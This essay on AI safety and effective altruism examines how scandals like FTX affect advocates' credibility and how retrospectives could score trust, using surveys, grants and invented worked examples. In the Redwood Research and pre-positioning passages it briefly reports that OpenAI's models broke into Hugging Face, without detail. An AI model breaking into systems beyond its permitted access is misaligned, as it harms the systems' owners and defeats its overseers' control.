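Judging by search data, most people quickly lost interest in the Climategate emails. William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith found that Google searches for "climategate" halved every six days (Kelly, 2014, *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science*). Searches for "global warming hoax" were higher in the year before the emails came out than in the year after. Carbon Brief cautioned in *What Google searches can and can't reveal about climate skepticism* that such searches measure attention, not opinion, and that some people typing "hoax" may have wanted a rebuttal. Another study, described in DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout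 Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014), found that interest in the emails grew on sceptics' blogs as public interest faded. A small hostile audience can keep a scandal available for later use, such as the 2026 memo's use of FTX.

Some surveys happen to avoid part of the problem. In late 2017, shortly before news broke of sexual misconduct in Haiti by staff of Oxfam Great Britain, Terence Wood of the Development Policy Centre had asked over 1,000 Australians how much they trusted aid charities. He put the same question to 500 people in March 2018 and found that average trust was 0.2 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, a difference small enough to be due to chance (Wood 2018, *Has the Haiti scandal caused a collapse in trust in Australian NGOs*). Another 500 people, assigned at random, answered a version that named Oxfam as an example, and their answers did not differ significantly from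 those of the other 2018 group. The lack of a clear drop in that group was therefore probably not due to people forgetting that Oxfam was an aid charity. However, answers to the Oxfam version did differ significantly from those of 2017, and Wood was unsure how to interpret this because the wording had changed.

### A comparison for FTX

The seven AI safety episodes resemble the climate emails much more than the retractions. FTX comes closest to a usable study, partly because EA's annual survey was already open when the exchange failed. *EA Survey 2022* reports average satisfaction of 7.26 out of 10 in 2020 and 6.95 among people who answered after the collapse. That fall of 0.31 is smaller than the 0.54 members reported from memory, so the size of the decline depends a good deal on the baseline. People who answered early also tended to be more engaged than those who answered late, although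 Rethink Priorities found a decline at every level of engagement.

A better study would ask how FTX affected AI policy groups' access to Congress, and would separate the loss of reputation from the loss of money. The Future Fund supported some organisations with no obvious EA identity, such as the Federation of American Scientists, while some EA groups took nothing from it. That allows four groups:

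| | Lost money from FTX | Lost no money from FTX |
|---|---|---|
| Public ties to EA | Damage from both | Damage from the name |
| No public ties to EA | Damage from the money | Comparison group |

Researchers would count each organisation's meetings with congressional staff and invitations to testify, month by month, from early 2021 to the end of 2023. If the counts for the groups in the right-hand column had followed similar trends until November 2022 and then diverged, the gap would estimate the damage from the name alone. ChatGPT's release would bias this estimate if it raised demand for some groups more than others. That might have happened if the EA groups worked on extinction and the others on discrimination or jobs, so the study would have to match organisations by subject.

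Such a study needs a list of each group's ties as they stood in October 2022, because some people have since played down their ties. It also needs records of meetings. Witness lists for hearings are public, but lobbying reports do not name the individual offices that lobbyists contacted, and most staff calendars are private. Advocacy groups could supply their own calendars, although those that had lost most of their access might be less willing to.

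Even with perfect records, the field is probably too small. Suppose each of the two groups being compared had 20 organisations, and the yearly change in meetings typically varied between organisations by 50 percentage points (an invented figure). Chance alone would often produce a gap of 16 points between the groups, so researchers could reliably detect only effects of about 45 points or more. To detect a 6-point effect, the size Azoulay and his co-authors found, they would need about 1,100 organisations in each group.

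The other episodes offer even less usable evidence. The OpenAI crisis involved a single board. Nobody recorded who had read the pause letter. California's Senate voted on both of Scott Wiener's bills, but the votes are poor evidence about trust because an election changed the Senate's membership between them and the second bill was much weaker. Super PACs chose which races to enter, so the candidates they attacked differed from those they ignored. The attack on Altman's home and the campaign against EA reached the whole country within weeks of other major news about AI.

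Researchers can still measure trust before the next shock. Trials, elections and votes are scheduled in advance, and *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* mentions a plan to survey Americans just before and after Bankman-Fried's trial. For unscheduled shocks, the baseline would have to come from a standing panel of legislative staff and AI researchers who answer the same questions about the same named groups every few months.

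## Do retrospectives leave credibility out?

Better measurements of trust would change little if nobody used them to judge past work. A retrospective (a published assessment of what past work achieved) can easily count the papers, laws and new staff a project produced but ignore its effect on who believes AI safety advocates. Seven assessments by funders, organisations and commentators give some idea of how often this happens, though they are not a representative sample and critics of the movement's record wrote most of them.

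### What seven assessments counted

*Big Picture AI Safety* (Euan McLean, 2024), written for the research group FAR.AI, draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts. One question was whether the movement had made any big mistakes. Nine experts complained of too much abstract theory, eight of insularity and six of poor communication with the wider world. Four thought some advocates pushed views that were too extreme or strange. The AI researcher David Krueger instead thought advocates were too afraid to use sensational phrases such as "AI might take over", which are clear and get attention. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said the movement pursued money, influence and secrecy so keenly that many outsiders deeply mistrusted it.

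All of these are complaints about credibility, but McLean did not estimate how much had been lost. FTX is not among the main mistakes he lists, although the interviews began four months after the bankruptcy. The experts may have regarded it as effective altruism's mistake and not theirs. Nobody from MIRI took part, though several experts criticised the organisation. McLean also warned that not every topic came up in every interview.

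After FTX collapsed, one effective altruist argued that EA's community building (recruiting and organising members) might have done more harm than good. The writer reasoned that FTX would probably not have existed without EA's institutions, so those institutions may have caused about $8 billion of damage through the fraud. The writer put the chance that community building had been net negative at more than about 10%, and wanted EA groups to set public numerical targets for community building and account for it separately from direct work. The writer gave a figure for the fraud but not for the harm to EA's reputation, which is mentioned in brackets as possibly permanent.

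Ngo's *What just happened* (2026) is a history of the past decade of alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Ngo's main criticism is that the field set out to advance safety faster than capabilities but mostly did the reverse. He discusses credibility in connection with the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017. Donors had pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, so the grant looked like 3% of the total. But OpenAI reportedly received only $133 million of the pledges, which would make the grant more than a fifth of its charitable funding.

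Ngo argued that OpenAI's standing as an authority on alignment depended largely on the people who chose to associate with it. If so, advocates can lend credibility to a company they do not control. Ngo thinks they are doing this again. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to him, quotes his list of four current strategies that risk repeating old mistakes, one of which is trusting Anthropic too much.

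Readers of *The AI people have been right a lot*, a retrospective by the journalist Dylan Matthews, described both gains and losses in credibility. One thought it easy to believe that EA would have achieved more by sticking to malaria nets and caged hens, partly because AI safety had alienated people and slowed EA's momentum. That is spillover from AI safety to EA, the reverse of the FTX case. Another reader, who had dismissed a forecast of human-level AI by 2047 as "ludicrously optimistic", now thought the AI safety community had been right about AI progress.

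In its progress report on 2025, the Centre for Effective Altruism judged that public opinion of EA had at least stabilised. Anton Leicht (2025), in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, counted credibility as experts among the movement's two main assets but did not estimate its value.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) does not discuss credibility or how the foundation's grants affect trust. The foundation, formerly Open Philanthropy, reported that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected them to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It called the dollar figures a proxy for promising opportunities. It also reported making decisions faster, and gave the example of approving $10 million for a mathematician's new institute 12 days after the first conversation.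 This was an update on giving and not a full retrospective, so the omission of credibility is only weak evidence of how the foundation judges its work.

One of those grants shows what such a discussion might cover. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Redwood's chief scientist had helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and critics had already used Redwood's EA ties to question that investigation. The money will pay for more research but may also make Redwood's independence easier to attack. More grants of this size may follow, since the foundation expects a wave of new donors. In *The Flood*, Leicht warned that only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington were able to use such money, and that overextending them would invite "forceful backlash".

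| Assessment | Credibility | How it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Argument about EA community building after FTX | Mentioned | Possible permanent damage, with no figure |
| *Big Picture AI Safety* | Mentioned | Insularity, off-putting messages, mistrust |
| Leicht | Mentioned | An asset that a mass movement could ruin |
| Centre for Effective Altruism on 2025 | Mentioned | Public opinion of EA at least stable |
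| *What just happened* | Mentioned | Credibility lent to OpenAI |
| Replies to *The AI people have been right a lot* | Mentioned | People alienated, forecasts that came true |
| Coefficient Giving | Absent | Money, speed and size of grants |

Six of the seven retrospectives mention credibility, but none quantifies it, so readers can't weigh it against a grant or a law.

Donors' trust is a partial exception because, unlike a legislator's trust, it leaves a record in the money they give. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, the funding it directed from donors other than its main one more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million. Coefficient Giving sorts its AI safety successes under visibility, safeguards and capacity in a separate account of ten years of grants, and a gain in trust could fall under any of these.

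### The case for an undercount

When groups share a reputation, an act can earn one group trust while reducing trust in the movement overall. Suppose a protest earns its organiser 3 units of trust but loses 30 other groups 0.3 units each (invented figures). The organiser's review would show a gain of 3, although the movement had lost 6. Even if every group reviewed its own results honestly, they would miss the net loss unless somebody added the results up, and the 30 groups might not know what had caused their small losses.

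Reviews that ask people in the field how they got there have a different limitation, which is that they miss people who were put off and now work on something else. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving, argued from surveys and conversations that earlier recruitment and training had large effects on people who now work on AI safety. That is reasonable evidence of whom the programmes attracted, but it cannot be used to count the people they put off.

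Some harm to credibility also appears only after the review. A reader of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* described how advocates took technocratic proposals to the Biden administration because it was in power. The administration adopted some of them, and in the reader's view that alone created lasting Republican opposition to a cause that had been fairly neutral. A review in late 2023 would have recorded the executive order on AI but no backlash. The reader offered no evidence that the order caused the opposition, and technology investors were lobbying Republicans against regulation anyway. But the example shows how a review that was accurate when written could be wrong three years later.

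Retrospectives can also miss gains. People who work on policy in Washington often cannot talk about their part in a bill or an executive order, because the officials they helped want the credit or were promised confidentiality. If such silence is common, published accounts make policy work look worse than it is, because scandals are public. Retrospectives could therefore understate either gains or losses in credibility.

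### The case against

One objection to counting credibility separately is that it is valuable only for what it later helps to achieve. If legislators pass a law because they trust an advocate more, counting both the trust and the law counts one benefit twice. This is right for old projects whose effects have finished. But most of the outcomes of a campaign that ended last year have yet to happen, so counting its effect on credibility would cause little double counting.

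Others doubt that anyone can measure it. Ngo has argued that even cost-effectiveness, a much more familiar idea, is "simply not very useful" in AI safety, partly because the field lacks talented people more than money and money cannot buy them. EA had a similar dispute in December 2022 over the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, as a conference venue. Some people wanted to set appearances aside because they are hard to predict and invite motivated reasoning. *You should factor optics into EV calculations* (2022) replied that the same is true of almost everything EA does outside its most empirical work on global poverty. (EV is expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.)

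The reply is fair, but the sceptics worried more specifically that someone who says even a 0.1% chance of a scandal is too much has usually fixed on one vivid disaster. That person ignores equally unlikely disasters that caution could cause, such as driving away serious people by seeming to care more about style than substance. Most people want to be liked, which consistently leads them to overrate the danger of a scandal. People who enjoy a handsome venue, however, may overestimate how much good it does. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, Ngo similarly accuses people at AI companies of "extremely motivated reasoning" about what would have happened without their work. These biases are a good reason to have somebody outside the project do the scoring.

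The most serious objection is that scoring credibility rewards timidity. Open Philanthropy's early funding of MIRI is a possible example. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007, and later wrote that MIRI's lack of endorsements from relevant experts had been the most important fact about it. Open Philanthropy made its first AI safety grant in 2015. Two years later it gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups nearly $10 million and OpenAI $30 million. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, explained that MIRI's line of research had "not gained much support among AI researchers" and so would do little to attract newcomers to the field. In *What just happened*, Ngo objects that the foundation was deferring to people who did not yet take the danger seriously.

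Ngo acknowledges that he now does the kind of research MIRI did, but some readers of his essay were less sure of the value of that research. One had helped produce some of it and loved it, but thought it had little to do with the AI systems companies are building, and left others to judge whether it deserved money. If that reader is right about its relevance, a larger grant to MIRI might have achieved little. Still, Dewey's reason would have counted against any unpopular idea, including a correct one.

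Advocates face the same pressure. About ten civil society groups took catastrophic risk seriously in private, but the joint document they sent to an international consultation named no specific risk. They feared that officials who disagreed with one would stop reading. A score based only on officials' reactions that week will favour this approach over the blunt warnings that Nate Soares of MIRI recommends. A better score would also count the harm of leaving risks unnamed, because the cautious document will have achieved very little if those officials later face a crisis that nobody warned them about.

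### Reputation and public relations

Anna Salamon's *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not* (2021) draws a distinction that answers part of the timidity objection. People protect a reputation by keeping to a fixed standard and trying to be known for it. Salamon's example is the Lannister family in *Game of Thrones*, who always pay their debts. Managing public relations (PR) means trying to guess which words will upset people, especially journalists, and avoiding those words. Salamon thought this second habit makes people fear imagined dangers and eventually stops them from communicating anything.

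One reviewer agreed that these are different procedures, because keeping a standard is a task with limits, unlike avoiding all offence, but was unsure that "honor" and "PR" were the right names. Another wanted examples and advice on applying the idea.

The distinction suggests that a retrospective should score conduct an advocacy group controls, such as whether it disclosed its funders, corrected its errors and said the same thing in private as in public. A group can score well on these criteria after issuing a blunt warning, but it would score worse for giving a misleading answer about a publicist, even if nobody found out.

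Standards of honest conduct do not prevent all reputational damage. The perjury clause in SB 1047 broke no such standard, but it let opponents claim that founders could go to jail. People drafting a bill also have to guess how hostile readers will use it. Good conduct also does not protect a group from damage caused by others associated with it, as careful effective altruists discovered after FTX.

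### Saving trust or using it

Leicht wrote *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025. He argued that AI safety already had genuine public support and the respect given to experts, and that an organised mass movement could ruin both.

Leicht's argument about public support concerns what politicians learn from it. Five thousand angry callers matter little as votes, but they suggest that many more people feel the same. If a donor recruited the callers, they suggest much less, and officials may start to dismiss unprompted calls too. Experts would also get the blame for the worst behaviour of protesters who shared their funders. Leicht accepted that radical groups can help moderates if the public sees the two as separate, but he thought shared funding made that unlikely. He also doubted that a movement could keep up with the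 technology. Supporters who had rallied for a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have been defending an unworkable demand by the time he wrote.

He preferred narrow organisations with their own constituencies, and gave Encode as a good example. A year later, critics still included Encode on their maps of EA money, so its narrow identity did not protect it from that kind of criticism. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, "doomers" in general were blamed, which fits his warning better. But Transformer drew the opposite lesson, suggesting that the violence may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into politics.

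Expert standing may also be losing its value. Leicht observed in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that policymakers had not yet formed opinions about AI when advocates approached them in 2023, but now they have, and they treat safety advice much like any other lobbying. That would weaken the case for giving up a mass movement to protect expert standing.

Other writers treat trust as something to build before a crisis and use during one. *You yes you need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, whose title refers to the weeks before Covid lockdowns, recommends planning for a shock that suddenly makes a lot of political capital available. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm proposes circulating short, technically sound policy proposals in advance, so that officials remember them when the problem becomes urgent. After the Hugging Face break-in, lawmakers sought out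 Soares, who had been giving the same warning for years, which gives this idea some support.

Trust fades, so an advocate who saves it for a crisis will have less to use when the crisis comes. Suppose an advocate has 10 units of trust, which shrink by 25% a year, and a crisis would triple what each unit can achieve (these figures are also invented). Using them now is worth 10. Using them in a crisis three years from now is worth 10 × 0.75³ × 3, or about 12.7, and in a crisis four years away only 9.5. Waiting is therefore better only if the crisis comes within about 3.8 years. Regular contact with officials would slow the fading and give the advocate chances to be useful in the meantime.

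Leicht and the crisis planners both want officials to have trusted experts to call. Leicht disagrees with the people building a movement about whether a public campaign beforehand makes officials more likely to call these experts or leads officials to see them as campaigners, and nobody has tested which it does.

### Scoring a failed bill

Suppose a safety bill fails and has no direct effect, but the campaign made legislators trust its backers more, a gain of 2 units in the first year, and AI researchers trust them less, a loss of 1.5. The figures are invented, and a unit is whatever amount of direct good the evaluator would accept in exchange. Both effects then fade, as in the stock equation. An effect that starts at g and loses a share d of what remains each year totals g ÷ d over time.

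If the gain among legislators and the distrust among researchers both fade by 25% a year, the total is (2 − 1.5) ÷ 0.25 = +2. But legislators leave office, while researchers may stay in their field for decades and remember. If the researchers' distrust fades by only 10% a year, the gain is still 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8, but the loss becomes 1.5 ÷ 0.10 = 15, so the total is −7.

| Running total after | Both fade by 25% a year | The loss fades by 10% a year |
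|---|---|---|
| 1 year | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 years | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| 5 years | +1.5 | 0.0 |
| 10 years | +1.9 | −2.2 |
| All years | +2 | −7 |

A review after two years could hardly distinguish these cases. If the gain fades by 25% a year, the loss must fade by more than about 19% a year for the bill to have been worth proposing. Nobody has measured either rate for legislators or AI researchers.

The verdict also depends on when the evaluator expects the decisive choices about AI to come. Someone who expects them within four years can ignore most of the researchers' lingering distrust, and would give the bill a small positive score in both columns. Someone who expects them in 20 years has to count that distrust, so two reviewers could agree on every fact about a campaign and still disagree about whether it was a mistake.

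### Counting each effect once

Evaluators can avoid double counting by choosing a cutoff date, as accountants do. They count the outcomes that happened by that date and add only the credibility that can still affect later outcomes.

In the case of the failed bill with the slower-fading loss, legislators' trust has produced 3.5 units of benefit by the end of the second year and researchers' distrust has done 2.85 units of harm, a net gain of 0.65. After that, the trust will produce another 8 − 3.5 = 4.5 units of benefit, and the distrust will do another 15 − 2.85 = 12.15 units of harm. The remaining effect is therefore −7.65, and adding the 0.65 gives −7, as before. An evaluator who added the 0.65 to the full −7 would count the first two years twice.

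Evaluators also need to avoid double counting across projects. If trust from the failed bill helps a second bill pass, they can credit that help to either campaign, but a total for the movement should include it only once. Anyone evaluating both SB 1047 and SB 53 would face this problem.

Blame is harder to divide. The writer who linked EA's community building to $8 billion of damage may be right that FTX would not have existed without it, but FTX also depended on its investors and the cryptocurrency boom. Ngo argues that when two groups contribute to a harm that either could have caused alone, both are responsible, which seems right as a moral judgement. But attributing the whole $8 billion to every necessary contributor produces a total several times larger than the loss. The full figure is useful for considering what one contributor could have prevented. Calculating a movement's overall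 impact requires dividing that figure among the contributors, and there is no single correct way to do so.

### What to record before a project starts

People who know how a project ended will remember having expected it, so an evaluator needs a record from before it began. For a bill, that record could be a page long:

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Audiences and their present trust | 12 of 20 legislative offices answered the last request for a meeting, and 5 of 10 researchers agreed to review a draft |
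| Expected change, with a range | 2 to 6 more offices will answer next year, and up to 3 researchers will refuse |
| Fading | Half the gain gone in three years, and the loss perhaps lasting longer |
| Other groups at risk | Two groups with the same funder, one of which objects to the penalties |
| The alternative | A narrower bill, or no bill and a private briefing |
| Standards of conduct | Disclose all funding and correct false claims by allies as well as opponents |
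| Review | After one year and five, by someone the campaign does not employ |

The entry on other groups matters most for spillover, because it makes the campaign consult them before risking trust that they share. These groups should not have a veto, because the most cautious one would then decide everything. The entry on the alternative guards against timidity, because the campaign has to judge saying nothing by the same standards as the bill.

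Groups that work in confidence can give an outside reviewer a dated copy of their predictions. The reviewer would publish only a total, and only after enough projects had finished that no individual official could be identified. This would show that a group had predicted its part in a law before anyone knew the result, though it would not prove that the group caused the law.

Most grants, such as $5,000 for a student's summer project, are too small to need any of this, including a forecast of how Congress will view them. Such a forecast is probably necessary for a bill, a super PAC or a publicity campaign that other groups will have to answer for.
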